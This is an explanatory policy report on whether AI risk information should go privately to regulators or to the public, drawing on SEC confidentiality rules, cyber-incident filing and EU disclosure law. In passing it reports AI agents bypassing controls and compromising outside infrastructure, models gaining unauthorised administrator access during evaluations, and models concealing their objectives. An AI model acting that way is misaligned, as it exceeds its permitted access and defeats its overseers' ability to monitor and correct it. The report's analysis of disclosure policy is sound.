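# When AI Risk Information Should Go Privately to Regulators and When to the Public

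## What is AI risk information, and who might receive it?

AI risk information is what a developer, a tester or an outsider knows about an AI system's dangerous capabilities, failures, safeguards or incidents. Most of it originates inside a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold for which companies count). Other people often need this information, such as a hospital whose software has a fault it doesn't know about, or a legislature trying to judge a danger that only one company has measured. But some of it would also help attackers. Developers and governments therefore have to decide which information should go first, or only, to a regulator, how long the regulator should keep it private, and what should lead to its publication.

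Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a clear case of AI risk information early in 2026. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In one test, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave an earlier model known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked it to write exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

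While the model was still unreleased, Anthropic had to decide whom to tell about it. Software makers could repair their products if they knew. The US government had networks to defend, but it also had agencies that break into other countries' networks. Rival developers would probably soon have something similar. US law left much of the decision to the company. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to publish it. Developers also keep facing this choice. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones.

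### Six kinds of information

AI risk information falls into six kinds: capability findings, incidents and near misses, flaws in a model's safeguards, flaws a model finds in other people's systems, security and internal-use arrangements, and risk assessments.

A *capability finding* is a test result showing that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into networks. The Firefox result is one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy for models that reach a critical capability. The policy says only that the company will "aim to" tell governments about the model's relevant characteristics, the design and results of the tests, and the plans for reducing the risk, and the evaluators marked it down for vagueness.

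An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. US state AI laws use a narrower term, *critical safety incident*, for the incidents that developers must report.

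*Near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, belong with incidents because both show how a system fails in practice. For example, an AI agent might find a way out of its test environment, and an engineer might stop it before it accesses anyone else's computers. EU cybersecurity law, as quoted in *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025), limits the term to events that were "successfully prevented", which seems to exclude an attack that failed by luck. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points to security-critical sectors with a broader approach, which count near misses and precursors as incidents, including some equipment malfunctions in transport that hurt nobody.

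Developers also learn about flaws in a model's safeguards. The best-known example is the *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model ignore its safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several ways past the filters, including "universal" jailbreaks, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

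Flaws that a model finds in other people's systems are a separate kind of risk information, because the AI developer does not own the flawed system and usually cannot fix it. Using Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

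Security and internal-use arrangements cover how a company guards its models and how its own staff use them. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, among other things, which employees have access to internal models, how long those models run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This kind of information will matter more if companies stop releasing their strongest models, because outsiders will not be able to test them. Mills found that withholding the strongest models was under debate at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

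A *risk assessment* is the developer's overall judgement of how dangerous a system is and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic has written one on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and gave internal documents to METR, an independent evaluator, so that METR could review the assessment.

These kinds of information overlap. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) concede that an advanced technique for making a model behave as intended is both a capability and a safeguard, so their scheme gives no sure answer about who should be told of it. Sorting information by kind still helps, because a single discovery can contain several pieces that concern different people. Mythos Preview yielded one capability finding, which concerned everyone, and thousands of software flaws, each of which concerned the maintainers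 of one project first.

### The possible recipients

Affected parties get the information first whenever they can do something about the danger. They include maintainers of a flawed program, businesses that have built products on a faulty model, and the owner of a website that an AI agent has entered.

"Regulators" here includes government bodies that test models or defend networks, as well as those that can issue fines. Kolt and colleagues say such a body needs the capacity to keep secrets, the technical skill to understand them, the legal power to act, and independence. Few agencies have all four, and "the government" is seldom a single recipient. Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) quotes an Anthropic official as saying the company briefed senior officials before any external release of its Mythos model. The discussions included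 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. Two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA still had no access, although other agencies were using it.

Other developers can act on risk information because their systems tend to share weaknesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which jailbreaks written for one language model worked on many others. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the industry body's members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. They have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks. Kolt and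 colleagues would limit such exchanges to companies that contribute, to prevent free-riding.

Vetted outside experts can look for problems the developer might overlook. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The public is everyone else. It includes users, investors, journalists, academics and voters, but also attackers and foreign governments, who can read anything a company publishes for the others.

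### Who, how much and when

Disclosing AI risk information involves deciding who receives it, how much detail they get, and when. Bommasani and colleagues identify what to disclose and to whom as the core issues. Kolt and colleagues add timing, but leave open whether it should be based on a set number of days before release or on when a model crosses a danger threshold. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows that recipients, detail, and timing can vary widely within one case.

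| Recipient | What it received | When |
|---|---|---|
| Senior US officials | Briefings on the model's offensive and defensive abilities | Before any external release |
| Eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others | Use of the model, to search their own and open-source software for flaws | For many partners, several weeks before the announcement |
| Software maintainers | Reports on flaws in their own programs | Flaw by flaw, as Anthropic works through its findings |
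| The public | An account of the capability, details of some repaired flaws, and coded commitments to others | 7 April 2026; the withheld details after a fix, or at most 135 days after the report to the maintainer |

The commitments in the last row are *cryptographic hashes*, short strings that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document, and any change to the document produces a different string. Anthropic publishes the hash of a flaw report first and the report later, so anyone can confirm that the report was not rewritten in between. The hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious, so the public has to take that on trust until the report appears. Each entry on the company's dashboard begins as a hash and a date, gains a severity rating once the maintainer has the report, and names the affected project only when the period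 of secrecy ends.

Other kinds of information can also be shared in more or less detail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four levels of detail a company could publish about an outside review: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. A detailed report may need *redactions*, which are marked omissions from a published document. The paper would allow redactions to protect security or commercial secrets, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. An outside evaluator might likewise get only a list of safeguards, or their measured error rates, or the exact thresholds at which the filters act. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), each increase in detail makes the testing more thorough but a leak more damaging.

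A *release trigger* is an event or date that ends confidentiality, such as a fix, a leak, an attack or a deadline. A developer can also disclose that it is withholding information before it releases the information itself, so that outsiders at least know what to ask for. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers who withhold something dangerous should immediately register that they are doing so and why, then release it when the risk has fallen.

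### The case for confidentiality

Misuse is the clearest reason for secrecy, since a report that explains how a model helped someone make a weapon may help others make one. But Bommasani and colleagues hold that developers need to be careful mainly with specific vulnerabilities, and can publish general facts about a risk without weakening security, especially if other models have already shown the same risk.

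Publishing details of unfixed software flaws creates an immediate danger. In April 2026 maintainers had yet to patch over 99% of the flaws that Anthropic had found, so publishing everything would have given attackers a list of flaws to exploit. Carlini and colleagues judged it irresponsible to give details. Seven months later, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, about one in eight. Withholding details gives maintainers less time than it once did, though, because an attacker with a comparable model can find the same flaws.

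Trade secrets give companies a reason to keep some risk information from the public. Charnock and colleagues note that the share of computing power a developer spends on internal work could reveal its research strategy and might push rivals to speed up their own work. They suggest giving regulators the figures and the public a summary. This reason for limiting the audience doesn't apply where competitors already know the facts.

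The last argument is about candour, the willingness to report bad news fully. Kolt and colleagues warn that requiring developers to disclose safety test results could deter some from testing rigorously. Aviation offers a partial answer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that EU rules combine a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the reporter and the removal of identifying details. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted a similar *safe harbour* for AI, meaning legal protection for those who report. These arrangements protect the reporter while still letting others learn from the event. Anonymity would be harder to achieve in AI because there are so few frontier developers that the details of a test may identify the company.

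### The case for publicity

People can protect themselves only from dangers they know about. A business that learns of a fault in a model can switch the model off, check its own product or warn its customers. The developer often cannot warn everyone affected privately, because it does not know who they all are. One model may be built into many applications whose users have never heard of it.

Publicity also lets people hold a company to account. Bommasani and colleagues would often prioritize public disclosure over disclosure to officials. They argue that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm, and that governments have limited resources. They take seriously the objection that companies may publish a great deal and change nothing, which critics call "transparency washing". They reply that disclosure needs clear standards and a plan for using the information.

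Independent checking also matters, because a company has an interest both in playing down a danger and in advertising a powerful product. Carlini and colleagues admit that withholding technical details makes some of their claims hard to verify. Vetted experts can do much of the checking in private, as METR and the government testers did. But if the company decides whether to release the experts' findings, readers may never get to weigh them.

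The remaining benefit of publication is that developers can learn from each other's failures and check their own systems for the same faults. The Frontier Model Forum's exchanges provide some of this learning without publication, but only to its members. Academics, small companies and the makers of freely downloadable models learn mainly from what is public.

### Two existing models

Securities law and computer security have both dealt with this conflict for decades, but they protect people in different positions. Securities law protects investors, who can refuse to buy a share but rely on the company for the facts they need to decide. Much of the law depends on whether a fact is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can let a company keep part of a required filing from the public for a stated time,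 which is called *confidential treatment*.

Computer security protects people from flaws they cannot see. Under its usual practice, *coordinated disclosure*, the people who can fix a flaw are told first, and the public is told after a fix or a deadline. The *embargo* is the agreed period during which those told first keep the flaw secret.

AI puts people in both positions. A bank deciding whether to build on a model, or a legislator deciding how to vote on a safety bill, relies on the developer's account much as an investor does. The owner of a website attacked by a stray AI agent made no decision about AI, and is more like someone running an operating system with a security flaw. The two approaches to disclosure also have opposite defaults. In securities filings, companies must publish information unless they can justify keeping it secret, whereas a software flaw is kept secret until the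 deadline forces disclosure.

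## What may a company file in confidence under securities law?

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a *registration statement* with the SEC, usually on a form called the S-1, and anyone can read the filed version on the agency's website. Once its shares are trading, the company must keep filing reports. According to Jia's *The LLM Public Offering*, an S-1 must contain everything the form asks for, plus any other material information needed to keep the rest from being misleading. It must also have a risk factors section that explains what makes the shares risky and how each risk affects the company. Jia notes that the disclosure rules do not deal specifically with modern AI. A developer's AI risk information therefore belongs in a filing only when it is material, which depends on its importance to investors and not on how many other people the risk could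 hurt.

Companies must also file their material contracts, as attachments called *exhibits*, and most secrecy in SEC filings concerns contract terms. A company must report such a contract within four days of signing it and file the text then or with its next regular report, according to *Redacted* (2023), an account of research on these filings by the business school SMU Cox. A contract can be material even though many of its terms are not. For example, investors in an AI developer might need to know that it depends on one cloud provider for most of its computing power, but not which building the servers are in.

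A company can depart from this default in three ways. It can apply for confidential treatment of part of a document, leave out certain immaterial terms without applying, or ask the SEC to review a whole draft privately before the company publishes anything.

### Confidential treatment

Rule 406 covers documents that a company files in order to sell securities. Rule 24b-2 covers filings under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which include the regular reports of companies whose shares already trade. The SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019), staff guidance better known as Disclosure Guidance Topic No. 7, sets out one procedure for both:

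1. The company files the exhibit publicly without the confidential passages, marks each gap, and notes there that the SEC has the missing text.
2. It sends the SEC a paper application with one complete copy of the contract, in which it identifies those passages.
3. It names the exemption in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request federal records, that would allow the SEC to withhold the passages, and explains why the exemption applies.
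4. It justifies the length of time for which it wants secrecy.
5. It explains, from its own circumstances, why investors can do without the information.
6. It agrees in writing that the SEC may pass the text to other government agencies and to Congress.

SEC staff review every application. They raise questions by telephone, and the company answers in writing. If they approve the request, they post an order on the SEC's website alongside the company's filings. They also post refusals, which the company can ask the commissioners to review. The missing text stays private throughout this process. A reader of the contract can therefore see where text is missing and check whether an official has approved the omission.

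The company may not use this procedure to leave out material information, even if it has always kept that information private. If the staff think a passage may be material, they raise it with the company and, if they can't agree, ask it to amend the filing. They also ask for an amendment when a company has blacked out more than it normally keeps private.

That limit suits contract prices better than dangerous information. Publishing a price mainly hurts the company that agreed to it, so the SEC can reasonably put investors first. But suppose a developer's contract with a cloud provider described an unrepaired weakness in the servers that store its models. If the weakness were serious enough to sway a reasonable investor, it would be material, and the company could not redact it, even though publication would help anyone trying to steal the models. The SEC's staff consider what investors need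 and what the company normally keeps private, but not whether publication would harm anyone else. A developer might avoid the problem by telling investors that a weakness exists without saying where it is, but the rules leave developers to find that solution themselves.

The SEC's staff seldom refused an application, but they sometimes approved one only after the company had reduced or changed its redactions. Wilhelm and Byrne, two securities lawyers, report the SEC's figures for 2014 to 2018. The agency formally denied one request, and companies withdrew 1% of requests after the staff found the information too material to hide. Approval followed changes to the redactions in 11% of cases.

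Some of the hidden terms may also have been material. For years, companies that wanted to redact a term had to show that it would harm them if competitors saw it, yet was unimportant to investors. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon call these criteria "inherently contradictory" in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (2022). They compared companies that filed redacted contracts between January 2007 and April 2019 with companies that filed complete ones. After a redacted filing, the share price took longer to reflect information, and insiders traded more of their company's shares. Both results suggest that some redacted terms mattered to investors, but they don't show whether the terms in any particular contract did. Companies that redact may also differ from other companies in ways that slow down prices.

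*Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* suggests that some managers have used confidentiality requests to hide trouble, while others have used them to protect trade secrets. The study measured how heavily short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were betting against each company at the time of its request. Poor results tended to follow when the bets were unusually heavy, and good results when they were light. An AI developer with an embarrassing test result would be similarly tempted to hide it.

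Permission lasts for a set period. When it is about to run out, a company whose contract is still material has up to three options. It can refile the exhibit in full, if nothing in it still needs protection. It can apply for more time. If the SEC issued the original order less than three years ago, the company can use a short form, in which it affirms that its earlier application is still accurate, names the new period and briefly explains the request. An older order requires the full application again, but the company can instead switch to newer rules, under which it needs no permission. The SEC's staff expected many companies, perhaps most, to switch. So companies now have to disclose rather little when an old order expires.

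### Redacting without permission

Since March 2019, the SEC has also let companies redact immaterial terms from an exhibit without first getting its approval. A company that does this has to flag the exhibit in the index, state prominently on the exhibit's first page that it has left something out and why, and put brackets where the words were. It gives the SEC the full text only if the staff ask for it. Wilhelm and Byrne add that these redactions do not expire. Most companies now use this route, although the older one remains open and a few kinds of filing still require it.

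SEC Commissioner Jackson (2019) dissented in *Statement on Final Rules Implementing FAST Act*, objecting that the staff would no longer review redactions beforehand or receive the redacted text. The FAST Act was a 2015 transport law that also told the SEC to simplify its disclosure rules. Jackson expected companies to redact more freely. He also expected investors to demand compensation for the extra uncertainty, since they could no longer assume that an official had looked at the redacted text.

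The majority answered that little would change, because the staff had hardly ever turned a request down. But the SEC conceded that companies might now hide information that the staff would not have let them hide. Wilhelm and Byrne estimate that companies filed 4,247 redacted exhibits in 2022, about 61% more than the yearly average of 2,635 from 2012 to 2018. Over the whole period, the number of public companies fell by about 8%, excluding shell companies that exist only to buy another business. If the staff would still have wanted changes to 11% of those exhibits, as they did with requests under the old system, around 470 exhibits a year would contain redactions that go too far. This is a rough guess, because one request could cover several exhibits, and many of the new redactions may come from small companies that had trivial secrets and had not thought an application worth the cost.

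Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, using a different measure, found a smaller rise of 23% in the frequency of redaction. They also found that trading by insiders around redacted filings became more pronounced after the change, while prices absorbed information at the same speed. Wilhelm and Byrne are fairly relaxed about the effect on investors, provided the SEC maintains strong oversight. But they admit that nobody can really measure how much material information companies now hide improperly, because researchers can't read it.

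The SEC can still review some filings afterwards. Skadden (2024), a law firm's guide for companies, says the staff write to ask for a paper copy of the full exhibit with the redactions highlighted. The firm advises companies not to defend their redactions at that stage. According to National Law Review, the SEC later publishes letters showing that a review opened and closed, but not the staff's comments or the company's replies. When the review ends, the SEC returns or destroys the company's papers if the company has followed the correct procedure. This reduces the risk of a leak, but it would be a poor arrangement for AI, because a regulator investigating a failed safeguard would want to know what the developer had said about that safeguard a year earlier.

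### What "confidential" means

Three months after the SEC relaxed its rules, the Supreme Court made it easier for all federal agencies to keep companies' information private. FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential". In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a newspaper had requested government data on how much individual grocers took in through food stamps, according to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The parties disputed what "confidential" required.

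Courts used to require evidence that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. *Confidential Treatment Applications and SEC Disclosure Guidance*, by Breheny, Ganem and Kim, explains that the Supreme Court dropped this requirement. Commercial or financial information now counts as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court said information qualifies "at least" where both conditions are met, which leaves open whether it could qualify without the government's promise. Six justices joined the majority, which overturned a lower court that had relied on long-standing precedent, according to SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption*.

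The SEC then brought its own rules into line by removing the competitive-harm condition for redacting exhibits in November 2020. A company may now redact a term if it judges the term to be immaterial and of a type it treats as private, according to Troutman Pepper's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts*. The change resolved the contradiction that Thompson, Urcan and Yoon had identified, but it did so by letting companies redact terms whose publication would hurt nobody.

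The decision also affects AI information outside securities filings, because Exemption 4 applies to what companies give to any federal agency. If a developer gave an agency the results of a dangerous-capability test under a promise of privacy, and the results counted as commercial information, the agency could refuse a journalist's request for them without having to show that publication would cause harm or weigh the benefit to the public. At the SEC, a company seeking confidentiality must also satisfy the rule against hiding material information, which protects investors. An agency that collected AI risk information would have no such rule unless its own law supplied one.

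### Private review of a draft

A company can also show the SEC an entire draft registration statement before the public sees any of it. SEC staff comment on the draft, and the company revises it. Since 2012 this option has been open to *emerging growth companies*, a legal category for younger and smaller businesses, and some foreign companies had a similar arrangement. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) extended the option to every company making a first public offering. According to the law firm Fried Frank (2025), the SEC extended it again in March 2025, so a company may now submit a draft for any offering, however long its shares have been trading.

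A company must make its filing public shortly before it starts selling. In a first offering, it must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before the *road show*, the meetings at which the company and its bankers pitch the shares to investors. If there is no road show, it must publish at least 15 days before the date on which it asks the SEC to let the sale go ahead. The 2025 extension did not change these periods. For later offerings by a company that is already public, the minimum is two business days, and only the first draft can be private.

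The company also has to publish the drafts it submitted in private. Readers can compare them with the final version and see which warnings the company added or toned down. The SEC releases its staff's comments and the company's replies later, at least 20 business days after the registration statement takes effect.

This arrangement has an obvious gap, because the company does not have to publish by a particular date. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements*, it promises only to publish at least 15 days before any road show. It may revise its draft in private for as long as it likes, and if it abandons the offering, it never has to publish. Investors lose nothing by this, because nobody can buy the shares in the offering until the document is out. An AI model, by contrast, may already be in use, and harming people, while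 the regulator is still reading about it.

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic went through this process in 2026. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, without giving a price or number of shares or committing to a sale. It filed publicly on 26 October. Anthropic (2026) launched its road show on 10 November, 15 days after the public filing, which was as early as the rule allowed. The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) expected trading to begin the next day. The SEC's staff therefore had nearly five months with the drafts before the public filing, and investors then had about two weeks to read it before the road show. The staff's comments cannot appear before mid-December, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the SEC pressed Anthropic to say more about AI risk.

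Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's filing came to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's stock-market debut. Some of the AI risk information was fairly specific. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

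Anthropic also told investors that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, according to passages quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It conceded that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already bypassed them, but the passages don't explain how. A developer can therefore comply with the SEC's ban on hiding material information by publishing the material fact and keeping the dangerous detail confidential, as Anthropic did.

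Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights Anthropic's statement that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. The company warned that unintended behaviour by these models could undermine that work, introduce weaknesses into its systems, or affect the training of later models. It added that it might become less able to measure such behaviour because the models were getting better at concealing their objectives.

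A week after the public filing, Anthropic amended it, mainly to add its third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended risk factors also included a new statement that Anthropic expected it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Under the company's published safety policy, meeting that threshold brings extra safety rules. A developer might otherwise have shared such a forecast, about models nobody outside the company has seen, only with a regulator or with no one.

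In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI companies, calls S-1s "mostly repetitious boilerplate", meaning standard text that lawyers put into every filing. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions the risk to human survival only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger a good deal. The sentence on existential risk quoted by ABC News is in the passive voice. It opens with "Concerns have been raised" and attributes some of them to people inside the company without naming them. The concerns are about very advanced systems that lack proper safeguards, especially if people misuse them or let them run with a high degree of autonomy.

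The complaint is fair about the general warnings. A reader who is told that AI could be catastrophic does not learn how likely Anthropic thinks that is, or what evidence it has. The complaint is less fair about the four models, because there the company was describing past events that an investigator could check. Before any frontier developer had filed, Jia predicted that filing would force these companies to give a legally enforceable account of the risks they pose. The passages about those events come closer to that than the rest of the filing does. Anyone using the filing to learn about AI risk has to pick such statements out of some 90 pages of warnings.

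Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects instead that the company covers AI's risks to its shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti found one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI, and nothing about workers losing their skills because of it. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover harm to third parties. Much of this gap comes from the law. The SEC requires a company to explain how each risk affects the company itself, so a developer could comply in full and still leave out any harm that would not affect its own finances.

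### What AI rules could borrow

The three procedures differ in how much they reveal about what is missing, and in how the secrecy ends.

| | Confidential treatment | Redacted exhibits since 2019 | Private review of a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public see that something is missing? | Yes, from marked gaps and a posted order | Yes, from brackets and a notice on the first page | Only if the company announces the draft |
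| Does the company give a reason? | Yes, a detailed one to the SEC | Only a standard statement | No |
| Does the regulator have the full text? | Yes | Only if it asks | Yes |
| What ends the secrecy? | A date, which the SEC can extend | Nothing | The approach of the road show |

Confidential treatment is the closest thing to a model that lawmakers could adapt. A developer that left the details of a jailbreak out of a published risk assessment could mark the omission, give a regulator the complete version, explain why publication would be dangerous now, and propose a date for reviewing the decision. The requirement that companies let the SEC share the text would also be worth copying, because the agency that receives an AI report may not be the one that can judge it or warn the operators of a power plant.

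The ban on omitting material information would need rewriting for AI, where the most important details can also be the most dangerous. A workable version might forbid developers to hide that a danger exists or how serious it is, but let them withhold instructions for exploiting it. The regulator would need the full text to check that they had withheld only those instructions. Experience since 2019 suggests that companies redact more when nobody routinely checks, and that outsiders then have no good way to find out whether they have redacted too much.

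Lawmakers would also have to choose the event that forces publication. The road show works as a trigger because it comes before investors take on any risk. The closest equivalent for AI is the release of a model, and a rule could require developers to publish a set number of days beforehand. But that rule would never apply to a model used only inside the company, just as the SEC's deadline never arrives for a company that calls off its share sale. For those models, secrecy would have to end on a fixed date or at an event such as the start of large-scale internal use.

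## When must a company tell all investors, and when may it wait?

A company largely decides when to sell shares and when to publish the documents that go with the sale. Other rules require it to publish after certain events. In the United States, listed companies use *Form 8-K* to report important events between their regular reports. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has covered cyberattacks.

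### Four business days

A company must file under Item 1.05 after a cybersecurity incident that it judges to be material. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its effect on the company, including its finances. It is due within four business days of the judgement. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), a law firm, notes that the company must make the judgement "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, so there is no fixed limit on the time between an attack and the company disclosing it. A company that reasonably needs three weeks to work out what the attackers took can file nearly four weeks after discovering the attack and still be on time.

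Under the rule, which the Department of Justice (2023) quotes in its guidelines, a company may leave out technical details of its response, its systems and their possible weaknesses if publishing them would impede its response or repairs. This partly solves a problem with confidential treatment, which never lets a company withhold a material detail because it is dangerous. But the exception protects only the company's own repairs and has no provision for other companies that run the same vulnerable software.

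Item 1.05 also covers only some AI incidents. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five financial trade associations, gives the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event on or through a company's systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. The theft of a valuable AI model would qualify. An AI agent that left its developer's network and broke into somebody else's probably would not, unless it also compromised the developer's own systems. The victim might have to file if it were a listed company and the damage were large enough. The developer might still have to tell investors in another filing, as Anthropic did when it disclosed in its S-1 that four models had entered other organisations' systems.

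### When the government can delay publication

The US Attorney General can postpone a filing if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The company takes its request to the FBI, directly or through another agency. The FBI consults other parts of the government and sends the request to the Justice Department with its own assessment. The Department must then notify the SEC in writing before the four-business-day deadline. Asking for a delay does not extend the deadline, so a company that has no answer by then must file. The Department therefore advises companies to contact the FBI well before they finish deciding whether an incident is material.

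| Period of delay | Longest duration | Who decides | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days from the original due date | Attorney General | National security or public safety |
| Second | 30 more days | Attorney General | The same risk continues |
| Third | 60 more days | Attorney General, in extraordinary circumstances | National security only |
| Any further delay | No set limit | SEC, if the Attorney General says it is necessary | The SEC considers each request |

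The Attorney General can delay a filing by at most 120 days. If the Justice Department decides sooner that the risk has passed, the company must file within four business days of being told, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The Department can also delay only part of a filing, for example by letting the company publish the date of an attack but not its nature.

The Department's main question is whether *publication* would be dangerous, not whether the attack was. Its guidelines observe that cyberattacks frequently threaten security, but that news of them does so less often, and that prompt publication often benefits security as well as investors. It expects companies to have grounds for a delay in only three situations:

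- The attackers probably used a technique that has no well-known defence, such as an unpatched software flaw, and a filing could lead to more attacks.
- The attack mainly affected a system that holds sensitive government information, and publicity would expose it further.
- The company is repairing critical infrastructure, and revealing that it knows about the attack would undermine the repair.

Officials may have reasons the company doesn't know about, such as a confidential source or an imminent arrest.

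These grounds would work fairly well for AI. A jailbreak that no available safeguard can stop is much like an unpatched flaw, but an embarrassing test result would not meet any of the grounds.

The Department does not seem to have published a count of the delays it has approved. Ervine (2024), in *Cybersecurity*, cites a newspaper report in which Matthew Olsen, the official responsible for these decisions, said that the Department had delayed filings "on a number of occasions". In a later case, the Department approved a delay on 12 September 2025 for F5, which sells networking and security products. F5 filed about a month later and disclosed the date of the Department's decision. It said that the attack had not had a material effect on its operations and that it was still assessing the financial effect. The public can therefore eventually learn about a delay, but it is less likely to hear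 about refusals, because the Department reports those only to the company and to any agency that recommended the delay.

### Telling a regulator first

*Regulation FD* (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, restricts whom a company may tell before it tells the public. If a listed company gives material information to a broker, an investment adviser, a fund, or a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, the company must also give that information to the public. It must do so simultaneously if the disclosure was intentional, and promptly, usually within 24 hours, if it was accidental. The rule exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information secret.

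Telling regulators does not trigger the rule, which exists to stop favoured investors from trading on news before everyone else. A listed AI developer can therefore report a capability finding to CISA, or a jailbreak to government testers, without having to announce it publicly. Warning affected businesses takes more care. A bank that gets early access to a dangerous model to protect its systems may also own a brokerage, in which case the developer would need a confidentiality agreement with it first. Insider trading law still restricts what recipients can do with the news.

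### Delay under EU law

The EU starts from a broader duty to publish but leaves the decision to delay mostly to the company. Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires a company whose shares trade in the EU to publish *inside information* that directly concerns it as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, unpublished information that would probably have a significant effect on the share price. The company may delay if immediate publication would probably harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the information confidential, and it meets a further condition that protects investors from being misled. It usually needs no one's permission, and the delay has no maximum length. But a bank that wants to delay to protect the stability of the financial system needs its regulator's consent.

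A company that has delayed disclosure must publish as soon as possible if the information leaks, or if a rumour is accurate enough to suggest that it has leaked. Item 1.05 has no equivalent rule, although a leak might persuade the Justice Department that further delay is pointless. A leak rule would suit AI risk information because once attackers have the details, official silence mainly hurts defenders.

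Two changes to the EU rules applied from 5 June 2026. Companies no longer have to publish the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process, such as a merger negotiation, and can wait for the final event as long as they keep the steps confidential. The EU also replaced the condition that a delay must be unlikely to mislead the public with a requirement that the withheld information must not contradict the company's latest public statement on the same subject.

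For example, suppose a listed developer had publicly described a model as securely contained, then found price-sensitive evidence that the model had escaped. The developer could not delay publishing that evidence. A developer that had said nothing about containment would have more freedom to wait. This difference gives companies a reason to say less about safety.

### The campaign to repeal Item 1.05

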